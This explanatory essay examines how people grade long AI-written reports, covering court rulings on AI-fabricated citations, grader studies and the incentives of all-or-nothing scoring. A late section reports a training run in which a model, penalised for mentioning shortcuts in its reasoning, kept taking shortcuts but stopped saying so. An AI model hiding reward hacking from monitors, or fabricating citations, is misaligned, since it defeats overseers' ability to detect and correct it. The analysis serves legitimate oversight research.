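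The first case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state's attorney general had submitted declarations from two professors, Jeff Hancock of Stanford and Jevin West of the University of Washington. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained how this had happened and stood by his substantive points, and the attorney general asked to file a corrected version. Judge Laura Provinzino denied that request and excluded Hancock's testimony entirely in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, dated 10 January 2025.

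The plaintiffs had argued that the fake citations tainted all of Hancock's opinions. Provinzino agreed that the whole declaration should be excluded, but she did not say that his other statements were likely to be false. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and that his claims might be accurate. She objected that he had cited fake sources in a document signed under penalty of perjury, which she wrote "shatters his credibility with this Court". It troubled her that he normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so here. She also wrote that fake sources waste the time of the court and the other side, and that experts who cite them should face consequences as steep as lawyers do.

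The missing software check is a good reason to doubt the declaration's other citations, because the check would have covered them too. But that reason alone would support checking those citations and accepting a corrected version. Provinzino's other reasons concern what a court can expect from a sworn witness, so they would hold even if every remaining sentence were true. They make the exclusion partly a penalty, which may make the next expert more careful but doesn't help anyone work out which of Hancock's claims were right.

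Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration but kept West's, which the plaintiffs had also asked her to exclude, on other grounds. Both declarations mostly gave general background on AI and deepfakes, so she probably lost little information by excluding one. A reader who discards their only report on a company would lose a lot more.

The second case was *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic had to hand over as a sample. Anthropic's expert, Ms. Chen, proposed a 25% margin of error and cited a statistics article to support it. The citation gave a fictitious title and listed authors who had never worked together.

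One of Anthropic's lawyers had introduced the error. Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, explained that a colleague had found a real article with a Google search, and that she had given Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. It also introduced wording errors into two other citations. The lawyers missed all of these errors in their manual check, although they had opened the link and read the article.

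The publishers asked the court to throw out the whole declaration, as Provinzino had done. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), they also objected that the real article recommends a margin anywhere from 10% to 50%, and so does not establish 25% as a standard. This objection has nothing to do with AI and would be just as strong if the citation had been perfect, but a reader who decides that one false title is enough to reject the declaration may never reach it.

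In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck only paragraph 9 of a written declaration, the paragraph that relied on an article cited under the wrong title. She called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but distinguished it from those in *Kohls* because the article existed, the link led to it and a person had found it, so nobody had handed their judgement over to an AI. She was still concerned that someone could check the citation by hand and miss a completely different title. Nobody had certified that lead counsel had personally verified the content, as the presiding judge's standing rules required. She noted that the problem undermined the declaration's overall credibility and that this was a factor in her conclusion.

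Van Keulen therefore removed the affected part of Chen's evidence and believed the rest somewhat less, but she still used it. At the hearing, Chen and the publishers' expert had both accepted that any margin of error from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, near the strict end of that range, which meant a sample of 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs. By the usual formula, Anthropic's 25% would have required about 1 million pairs, and the publishers' 5% about 26 million. She explained her choice as a balance between the burden on Anthropic and the needs of the case, so it's impossible to tell how much Chen's reduced credibility affected it.

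The two judges ruled differently mainly because the errors showed different things about how the experts had worked. GPT-4o had supplied Hancock with sources, and two of them were invented, so the declaration had no support for the claims that cited them. Claude had garbled the description of a source that Chen's side already had, and anyone who clicked the link could still find the support. In both cases someone had also failed to catch the error, which is a reason to check every other citation but a much weaker reason to doubt what Hancock knows about deepfakes or what Chen knows about sampling.

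In both court cases, the opposing lawyers spotted the false citations, and the side that filed them had to explain in sworn statements how they got there. A reader who finds a false citation in an AI-written report usually has to work out the cause alone, and can start by checking whether the link opens a real article and whether that article supports the claim.

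## How people grade long model outputs

The lawyers who exposed the false citations in *Kohls* and *Concord* had a strong reason to look for them, because each one weakened the other side's expert. Most people who grade written work have no such incentive. In a survey of 30 peer reviewers in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in academic papers, 77% did not thoroughly check references and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

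Everyday readers of AI output say they check more than that, but often without comparing the output with another source. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 25% of those who answered described making such a comparison, though some may have done so without mentioning it. One person who never checked explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool.

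A wrong revenue figure can lower a report's grade only if the grader notices it. The experiments on grading therefore have to measure both how many errors graders find and how finding one affects the grade they give.

### Readers who flag a flaw and readers who miss it

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted one flaw in AI reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some participants saw flawless reasoning, while others saw reasoning that skipped a necessary step (an omission), contradicted itself, or included a detail found in neither the picture nor the text (a fabrication). All participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they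 would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Version of the reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The detection rates are probably too high. Participants only answered yes or no, so anyone who objected to a sound step in a flawed chain still counted as having found the flaw. If 15.5% of people would have flagged any chain, only about 28% actually spotted the omission, 63% the contradiction and 60% the fabrication. The question also prompted participants to think about errors, while ordinary readers of a report get no such prompt.

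Among people who saw a flawed chain, trust averaged 1.99 for those who flagged an error and 3.12 for those who did not. People who missed the flaw trusted the system about as much as people who saw a clean chain, whose trust averaged 3.23.

The gap of 1.1 points may not come entirely from noticing an error, because the researchers controlled who was shown a flaw but not who noticed it. Someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to say that the reasoning contains an error, and would have given a low trust rating anyway. Someone who disagrees with the verdict on moral grounds may search the reasoning harder. The order of the questions could also add to the gap, since a person who has just reported an error may feel that a high trust rating would look inconsistent.

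Comparing clean and flawed chains avoids most of this, because participants didn't choose which version they saw. Averaged over the three kinds of flaw, trust was about 0.76 points lower than for clean chains, and about 58% of participants flagged an error. If the flaw had no effect on the people who missed it, those who flagged it must have lowered their trust by about 1.3 points on average (0.76 / 0.58). That is slightly more than the raw gap between people who flagged an error and people who didn't. So noticing a flaw does seem to lower trust a lot, and temperament probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two groups.

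The experiment measured trust in the system's future judgements. Each chain led to a single verdict, so participants did not have 99 other claims to grade. The agreement ratings are the experiment's closest measure of how people graded the work itself, and they fell by less than trust did, from 4.21 to 3.38 for fabrications.

Omissions are the most worrying flaw in the table. They were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. Of the people who were shown reasoning with an omission, 27.5% both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other flaws. Some of them may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. In the 100-claim report, the equivalent might be a pending lawsuit that the report leaves out. If every sentence in the report were true, a reader who checked only those sentences would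 find nothing wrong.

### Does length hide errors?

Errors are harder to find in a long report, and a tired reader may skim. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer gave an analysis and then a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged.

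Participants were most likely to reject a wrong answer when it was of medium length. The estimated chance was 54% for medium answers, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. The chance that they accepted a correct answer was between 71% and 81% at every length.

These results can't settle the question for reports. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, so a "long" one was a single paragraph, and a 5,000-word report is more than 30 times as long. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of two or three per length, and the medium ones may have been answers to easier questions. Even without that problem, the uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

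The position of the errors also made them easier to catch in principle. Each wrong conclusion came directly after an analysis that supported the opposite conclusion, whereas a wrong revenue figure may not conflict with anything near it. Still, the study suggests that people can miss errors even in short texts. People whose only task was to judge whether an answer was right accepted many wrong answers of 150 words or fewer.

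### What annotators missed in 2023

Much of the concern about human grading comes from two 2023 studies of short outputs. Both used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Crowdworkers supplied many of the ratings that developers relied on at the time.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check model responses for various kinds of error, then carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers marked a factual error in 4.3% of ordinary responses, and the researchers in 20.3%. When the researchers told the models to write assertively, as if very knowledgeable, the crowdworkers marked factual errors in fewer responses (2.2%), although the researchers found them in more (24.6%). For responses in a cautious, uncertain tone, the figures were closer, at 7.1% and 12.5%.

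The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks are not a neutral standard, but the gap between their marks and the crowdworkers' is too large for that to explain all of it. The researchers told crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the workers earned £0.60 for checking two responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

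Park and colleagues later found a smaller effect of tone in the same direction. Averaged over all versions of the reasoning, 47% of participants flagged an error when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust ratings did not change with the wording. Confident wording therefore seems to make readers less likely to spot an error, rather than more forgiving of one they have spotted.

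The 2023 crowdworkers also had trouble distinguishing between different faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that belonged to a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less factually accurate. The crowdworkers still marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions, a pattern much like the horn effect in essay marking.

A separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A response could therefore get a decent overall score even when the crowdworkers had noticed a factual error in it.

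In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared false answers directly with short true ones. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, varying length, language errors and factual errors, and edited the results by hand. Minor factual errors were invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones were obvious, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Crowdworkers compared the answers two at a time, and 20 people with at least a master's degree compared a sample of 200 pairs.

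The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match, with a tie counting as half a win. The table converts their ratings into the expected result for a 100-word answer against a correct 50-word answer.

| 100-word answer | Against a short correct answer: crowdworkers | Against a short correct answer: graduates |
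|---|---|---|
| No errors | 67% | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 65% | 65% |
| Several minor factual errors | 59% | 49% |
| Several major factual errors | 58% | 31% |

Crowdworkers preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short one with none. Graduates did not, but they also considered length, and had no preference between a long answer with several minor errors and a short one with none.

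The second row is closest to the reader's problem. An answer with a single wrong number or invented name lost about two percentage points with the crowdworkers and three with the graduates. Graders did not reject the whole output over one error, most likely because most of them never noticed it. Wu and Aji concluded that people generally do not check facts thoroughly unless an error is glaring. Asking for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language improved GPT-4's judgements but not the crowdworkers', probably because a separate accuracy score is of little use to graders who haven't checked the facts.

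### Experts and long research reports

More recent studies have moved from crowdworkers to specialists, and from paragraphs to whole reports. Specialists miss a lot too.

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers in fields such as control theory and public health. Each expert proposed six research questions on topics they had published on, and AI systems wrote a report on each question. The experts then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged a sample of 40 claims from each. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were sentences from the reports to which the study team had added an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The experts knew that some items were tests and that their full payment depended on passing them.

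The experts got 60.8% of the hidden items right. Four in five of those items contained a planted error, so rejecting all of them would have scored 80%. The experts misjudged between about 24% and 49% of the planted errors, depending on how they did on the sound items. Real reports contain far fewer errors than this test did, and experts who expected most claims to be true would have been inclined to accept them. Most readers bring the same expectation to a report, though, and these experts had an unusually strong reason to be suspicious.

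The same people did much better when they had an argument to assess. In later rounds, when an AI agent disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the expert decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden items was 90.9%. Part of the improvement came from the agents, which became more capable from round to round, and the experts also saw the claims more than once. Still, judging a specific objection seems easier than finding a flaw unaided in a text that reads well. A second model's list of objections may help the reader of a long report more than another careful reading would.

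### One verdict on a whole report

In many studies of AI-written reports, researchers ask experts the simpler question of which of two or three reports they prefer. The answer depends heavily on whom the researchers ask.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts, most of them computer scientists with PhDs, rank reports in sets of three. The experts agreed with one another 55% of the time. They took 45 to 50 minutes per set, or about 16 minutes per report. At that pace, a grader would have less than ten seconds to read and judge each claim in the 100-claim report.

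Other groups of graders have agreed more often. Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates of 68% to 84% for comparable tests. The largest set of judgements comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for reports on law and science than on the arts or daily life.

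Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because one reader wants detail and another wants brevity. It also averages out when researchers compare AI systems over hundreds of reports, which is how Hwang and colleagues recommend using such rankings. But someone judging a single report has no average to rely on. If they reject it and a colleague would have accepted it, the wrong revenue figure may explain little of the difference.

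In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied why experts disagree. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance (68%) only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence.

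The published test keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one such confident researcher gave scores at least two points apart. To estimate how well a human would do on it, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did 77% of the time overall, and 83% of the time on the 50 proposal pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

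The 77% measures how often experts agree about proposals that one of them thought were clearly different in quality. It doesn't measure how often they are right, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. The best AI model in the original test, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. The models couldn't discuss their judgements with anyone, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans.

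The recorded discussions are more informative about errors than the scores are. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. But 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and the mistake came to light only through discussion with a colleague. A reader about to discard a report over an apparently wrong figure may also have misread it, and so has reason to show the page to somebody else first.

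In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more. Still, ten minutes is quite a long time for someone deciding whether to keep reading.

### Grading claim by claim

Claim-level grading replaces the single verdict with many small ones. For the 100-claim report, it goes roughly like this:

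1. Split the report into claims. "Revenue rose to $120 million, and Kathryn Olson became finance director" contains two.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, starting with the source that the report cites.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
4. Note which claims depend on others, so that a wrong profit margin counts as a consequence of the wrong revenue figure and not as a separate slip.
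5. Report the counts, for example 93 supported, three contradicted and four inconclusive, instead of "six out of ten".

Each step involves choices that change the result. Huang and colleagues graded whole sentences, because software often splits sentences badly, and failed a sentence if any part of it was wrong. Under that rule, the correct statement about Olson would be rejected along with the wrong revenue figure, just as whole-output rejection discards correct work because of one error.

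Graders can also have trouble finding the evidence for a claim. According to *DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write expert reports, many claims rest on a citation given several sentences or even sections earlier. For example, a profit margin on page 9 may come from a filing cited on page 2. A grader who checks only sentences with citations would miss these claims. A claim can also match its source and still be false if the source is out of date.

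Two common scores summarize citation quality. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. If 80 of a report's 100 claims have full support, recall is 80%. If the report has 120 citations and 90 of them support their claims, precision is 75%. One bad citation barely lowers either score, even if it is memorable.

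People agree far more about individual claims than about whole reports. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 complete runs of AI research agents, including the intermediate steps. Each run contained about 286 claims. The annotators' agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people judged which of two reports was better, they agreed 71% of the time, which is only 0.43 on a closely related scale.

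Each annotator spent 25 to 50 hours on the 20 runs, or between 1 and 2.5 hours per run, even at 10 to 20 seconds per item. At the same speed, the 100-claim report would take 17 to 33 minutes. That speed is realistic for comparing a number with a filing, but not for checking difficult scientific claims. Huang and colleagues note that a single one can take hours.

Claim-level grading should also protect the rest of a report from one salient error, because the grader has to find separate evidence against each claim before marking it down. None of these studies tests that. The crowdworkers who saw mismatched responses answered separate questions about separate faults, but their low opinion of the response still affected answers it should not have. The protection probably comes from checking the evidence for each claim, so a form with 100 boxes would help little if the grader filled it in from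 memory.

### Rubrics and missing content

Graders can't find what a report leaves out by checking the claims it makes. They need a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or do, preferably written before anyone has read the report. A rubric for the 100-claim report might list revenue for the last three years, the main competitors, any pending lawsuits and a recommendation based on the valuation.

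Suppose the rubric has ten items. The full report makes 100 claims, three of them wrong, and satisfies nine items. A more cautious report makes 40 claims, all correct, and satisfies five. The cautious report scores higher on claim accuracy, 100% to 97%, but the full report scores higher on the rubric, 90% to 50%. A grader who sees both scores can decide which matters more for the purpose, whereas the crowdworkers in 2023 had to make the same trade-off in a single click.

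Telling people what to look for may also help them notice when it is missing, though the evidence for this comes from AI models. Park and colleagues gave models the same flawed reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest flaw for the models to catch too. The models caught 31% of omissions when asked to look for errors in general and 79% when the prompt described the kinds of error. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of the chains of reasoning that had no errors. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%.

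Rubrics can produce very consistent grades. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators judged whether 12 reports satisfied particular rubric items, covering 3,695 item-report pairs. Agreement was 0.84, on the same scale as above, before a third annotator settled the disagreements. The annotators judged the reports without using outside knowledge, so they could all agree that a report satisfied "gives last year's revenue" even if the figure was wrong.

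Consistency also depends on what is being graded. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria. Their marks were usually similar, but mostly because they gave nearly every student similar marks. After a correction for chance, agreement was only 0.20, and it was lowest on content, such as the motivation and the methodology. Two people can agree more easily on whether a report "mentions any pending lawsuits" than on whether it "has a convincing approach", even if they score the approach on a numerical scale. Detailed grading of such qualities is also expensive. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid annotators about $28 for each comparison of the logic of two reports on several dimensions.

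### Which claims to check first

Few readers will grade every claim in a long output. One option is to check the claims that AI models disagree about. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested this on answers about heart disease. An expert who didn't know how the models had judged the claims reviewed 100 that an automated checker had accepted, and found five wrong. All five were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Of the claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of claims picked at random. These rates are rough because there were only five errors.

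Suppose a second model disputes ten of the report's 100 claims, and the same rates apply. Someone who checked those ten would find about three errors, but would most likely find none in ten chosen at random from the other 90. If the aim is to correct the report, it makes sense to check the disputed claims first.

Checking only the claims that look suspicious is a bad way to grade a whole report. If a report makes 100 claims and about five are expected to be wrong, a reader who checks ten suspicious ones and finds three errors may conclude that 30% of the report is wrong. To grade the remaining 90 claims, the reader has to check some that nobody had a reason to suspect.

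## Does rejecting the whole output help oversight?

Checking every claim in a 100-claim report can take a full working day, while a reviewer who rejects the report at the first wrong figure can stop there. Rejecting whole outputs might therefore help people who oversee a lot of AI work, even if it discards many correct claims. How much it helps depends on what replaces the rejected work and whether developers train the next model on the rejections.

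### The case for rejecting everything

One error is evidence of others, but how strong that evidence is depends on how many claims the reader checked and how they found the mistake. A critic of rejecting the whole report would say that a suspicious reader should first check a second figure from the same table. But some readers can't check further. Someone who spotted a wrong revenue figure only because they work for the company may have no way to test the report's legal analysis, and they may be right to switch to a better source if one is available.

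Rejection also saves time, at least on bad work. Suppose a reviewer checks a report's claims in random order, spends five minutes on each, and never misses an error. If 20% of the claims are wrong, the reviewer finds the first error after five checks on average, or 25 minutes.

Rejecting the whole output stops saving time as the work improves, because the reviewer has to check the replacement too. If 1% of claims are wrong, only 37% of 100-claim reports contain no errors. A reviewer who discards each report at its first error and orders a new one will check about 173 claims on average before a report passes, which takes over 14 hours. Checking the first report in full and correcting it would have taken 100 checks. The reviewer could instead mark the wrong figure and ask the system to repair it. That takes less time, but it keeps the other 99 claims, so it isn't whole-output rejection.

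Supporters can also argue that a strict standard rewards care. Judge Provinzino excluded Jeff Hancock's entire declaration over its false citations partly for this reason, since the next expert will probably check theirs. Rejections affect AI systems less directly. They change a model's behaviour only if its developers train on them, and that training favours whatever gets reports accepted, which may not be care. Lenient grading has the same weakness, so this objection counts against the strict rule only if strictness makes the problem worse.

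The rule is strongest for work that fails if any step fails. Nobody should rely on a theorem whose proof has a false step, or give a patient a dose calculated with a misplaced decimal point. Even then, the steps before the error may be sound, and the author may be able to repair the rest. A supporter of the rule can accept this and still refuse to use the theorem until someone repairs the proof. So the argument justifies rejecting everything that depends on the error. That may be the main result in a proof, but only the profit margin and the valuation in a company report.

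### Why factories reject a delivery over one defect

In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a random sample from a delivery instead of every item. Under a zero-defect plan, the buyer accepts the delivery only if the sample has no defects. Manufacturers have used this strict rule for decades, under conditions that justify it, and the US Department of Defense built a 1996 standard, MIL-STD-1916, around such plans.

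If a share p of the items is defective and the buyer tests k of them, the chance of acceptance is (1 − p)^k. Suppose the buyer tests 59 connectors from a delivery of 10,000. A delivery with 5% defects has about a 5% chance of passing, one with 1% defects has a 55% chance, and one with 0.1% defects has a 94% chance. One bad connector in 59 is a far higher defect rate than one in 10,000, so sending back the whole delivery over it is less harsh than it may look.

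The buyer draws the sample at random, sets its size in advance and uses a test that reliably detects defects. A reader who happens to notice a wrong figure has done none of these. Random sampling also takes more work than most readers expect. If five claims in a 100-claim report are wrong, a reader has to check 45 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At five minutes per claim, that takes nearly four hours.

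A reader who rejects a report over any error they notice also applies a stricter standard to longer reports. Let n be the number of claims, e the share that are wrong and d the reader's detection rate. The probability that a given claim is wrong and the reader notices is ed. If errors are independent, the chance that the reader notices none and accepts the report is (1 − ed)^n. The table uses an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40%.

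| Claims in the report | Chance that the reader accepts it |
|---|---|
| 25 | 90% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 200 | 45% |
| 400 | 20% |

The claims are equally reliable in every row. If the reader instead checked ten random claims thoroughly, a report of any of these lengths would pass about 90% of the time.

Some factories respond to a rejected delivery with rectifying inspection, which means testing every item and replacing the bad ones. A reader can do the same with a report of 100 claims by checking ten at random, accepting the report if all ten are right, and otherwise checking and correcting all 100. The reader will need the full check about one time in ten if 1% of the claims are wrong, and about nine times in ten if 20% are wrong. At the 1% error rate, the reader checks 19 claims per report on average.

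The procedure limits how many wrong claims get through, even when the reader doesn't know how accurate the system is. The more errors a system makes, the more often its reports get a full check. At worst, when about 9% of claims are wrong, an average of 3.2 wrong claims per report get through. This assumes that the checks catch every error, but it shows that a reader can use a strict trigger without losing any correct claims.

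### What the rule throws away

Discarding the reports is much more wasteful. In the earlier example, 90% of reports are careful, with 1% of their claims wrong, and 10% are careless, with 20% wrong. Out of 1,000 reports, a reader who catches 40% of errors and rejects a report over any error will reject nearly all of the 100 careless reports and about 297, or a third, of the careful ones. Three-quarters of the rejected reports are therefore careful. On average, about 98 of the 100 claims in each of these careful reports are right, so the reader loses about 29,000 correct claims from them.

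A reader who rejected a report only at the third noticed error would do far better, accepting more than 99% of the careful reports and still rejecting about 99% of the careless ones. This rule works because the careless reports in this example have about eight noticeable errors each. If 3% of their claims were wrong instead of 20%, no threshold for noticed errors would separate the two groups well.

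*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studies a benchmark that applies an all-or-nothing rule to long AI-written work. Nine AI agents each wrote research papers on 15 open problems. An AI judge marked every paper against a list of yes-or-no criteria for research integrity, such as whether the described method matches the code. A paper failed if it missed any criterion, and only 21 of the 135 passed.

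The agent running Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity criteria on average, yet only four of its 15 papers passed. Two other agents met 67% and 54%, and none of their papers passed, so the pass rate can't show which was better. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, while another described a model term that the final simulation never applied.

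A strict rule also magnifies small differences between judges. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. Its average failure rate on the criteria was only about five percentage points lower, but it passed 12 papers, while the original judge had passed six. This is unsurprising when a paper must meet every criterion to pass. With 17 independent criteria, a judge who fails 10% of them passes 17% of papers, and one who fails 5% passes 42%.

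Human experts did not settle the disagreements, so nobody knows which judge was closer to the truth. This is a problem for a person overseeing AI work, because a rejection may depend more on the judge than on the paper.

### Training on an all-or-nothing score

If developers train a model on such verdicts, it could learn to write shorter or vaguer reports instead of more accurate ones. In the table of report lengths, cutting a report from 100 claims to 25 raises its acceptance rate from 67% to 90% with no change in the model's accuracy. Replacing "revenue rose 20%" with "revenue grew strongly" also makes the claim much harder to contradict. Two experiments tested whether this happens, and their results conflict.

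Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained small language models by scoring each answer 1 if an AI checker found nothing in it that contradicted a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. In biographies written by the larger of the two models, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that training removed were wrong. An AI judge's ratings of the model's general answers stayed about the same.

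Training the model on a finer score, the percentage of an answer's claims that the web pages supported, reduced errors slightly less than rejecting the whole answer did, and it made the model's general answers much worse. In comparisons with another model's answers, its win rate dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%. The model had learned to write true but irrelevant statements and safe generalities. So partial credit can favour vague work too, at least when it is given as a percentage.

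Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that an all-or-nothing score made models say less. They wrote a rubric for each question and tested several scores on two small models. The table gives the results for one, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| Score used in training | Answers with no unsupported claims | Coverage of the rubric | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
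| None (before training) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |

In one model, the all-or-nothing score nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question asked for. In the other, coverage fell further, from 36% to 16%, and the number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. That model's answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. A score that combined the all-or-nothing verdict (50%), coverage (40%) and overall quality (10%) improved both support and coverage in both models.

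One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams defined failure differently. Chen and colleagues failed an answer only if the sources contradicted it, while Wang and colleagues also failed it if the checker could not find support for every factual sentence. Under the stricter standard, a model can lower its risk of failing by leaving out true but poorly documented facts. The strength of the penalty for changing from the original model also matters. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the all-or-nothing score led to short, uninformative answers in their experiment too.

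Both experiments used AI checkers and answers much shorter than a full report. The biographies were also an easy case because about 70% of their claims were wrong before any were cut. If a system gets 99% of its claims right, dropping half of them would remove mostly correct ones.

Long reports are also harder for this kind of training. The model writes several answers to the same request, and the training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average, so the training strengthens none of them. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong and the checker catches every error. A 100-claim report then has a 0.6% chance of passing, and a group of eight reports has less than a 5% chance of containing one that passes. In the other 95% of groups, every report scores zero, so the training can't favor a report with one error over a report with ten.

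### Fewer errors or less visible ones

The more serious incentive problem is that rejecting a whole report over one visible error rewards making errors harder to see as much as it rewards making fewer of them. The chance of acceptance is (1 − ed)^n, where e is the error rate, d is the detection rate and n is the number of claims, so the two rates matter only through their product. With 100 claims, an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40%, the chance of acceptance is 67%. Halving either rate raises it to 82%.

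Halving the error rate lowers the average number of wrong claims in an accepted report from 0.6 to 0.3, while halving the detection rate raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would see the same progress in both cases.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever features accepted reports have in common. Confident wording may be one such feature, since crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers even though those answers contained more. Whether training would reduce errors or hide them depends on which is easier for the model to learn, and that can't be determined from the formula.

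Training can change what is visible more than it changes what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

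The 61% figure measures a fall in the use of certain words, so it overstates the decline in open shortcut-taking. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently and 89 openly. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means it took 126 at the end, about 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

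In terms of the formula, the error rate rose and the detection rate fell. This supports the general worry that penalising visible faults can produce hidden ones. But the run had no human reader and no long report, the penalty was for shortcuts rather than factual mistakes, and the run wasn't part of any released model. We can't tell from it how strongly rejecting whole outputs would have this effect, or whether the effect would be stronger than with other ways of penalising errors.

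### Audits and lighter penalties for disclosed errors

The usual remedy for this kind of incentive is to have someone with a much higher detection rate check a random part of the work. Suppose a specialist who misses nothing checks ten random claims in each 100-claim report, and an ordinary reader checks the other 90. Halving the error rate now gives an acceptance rate of 79%, slightly more than the 76% from halving the ordinary reader's detection rate. If the specialist checks 50 claims, the gap widens to 70% against 55%, but few organisations could afford that for every report.

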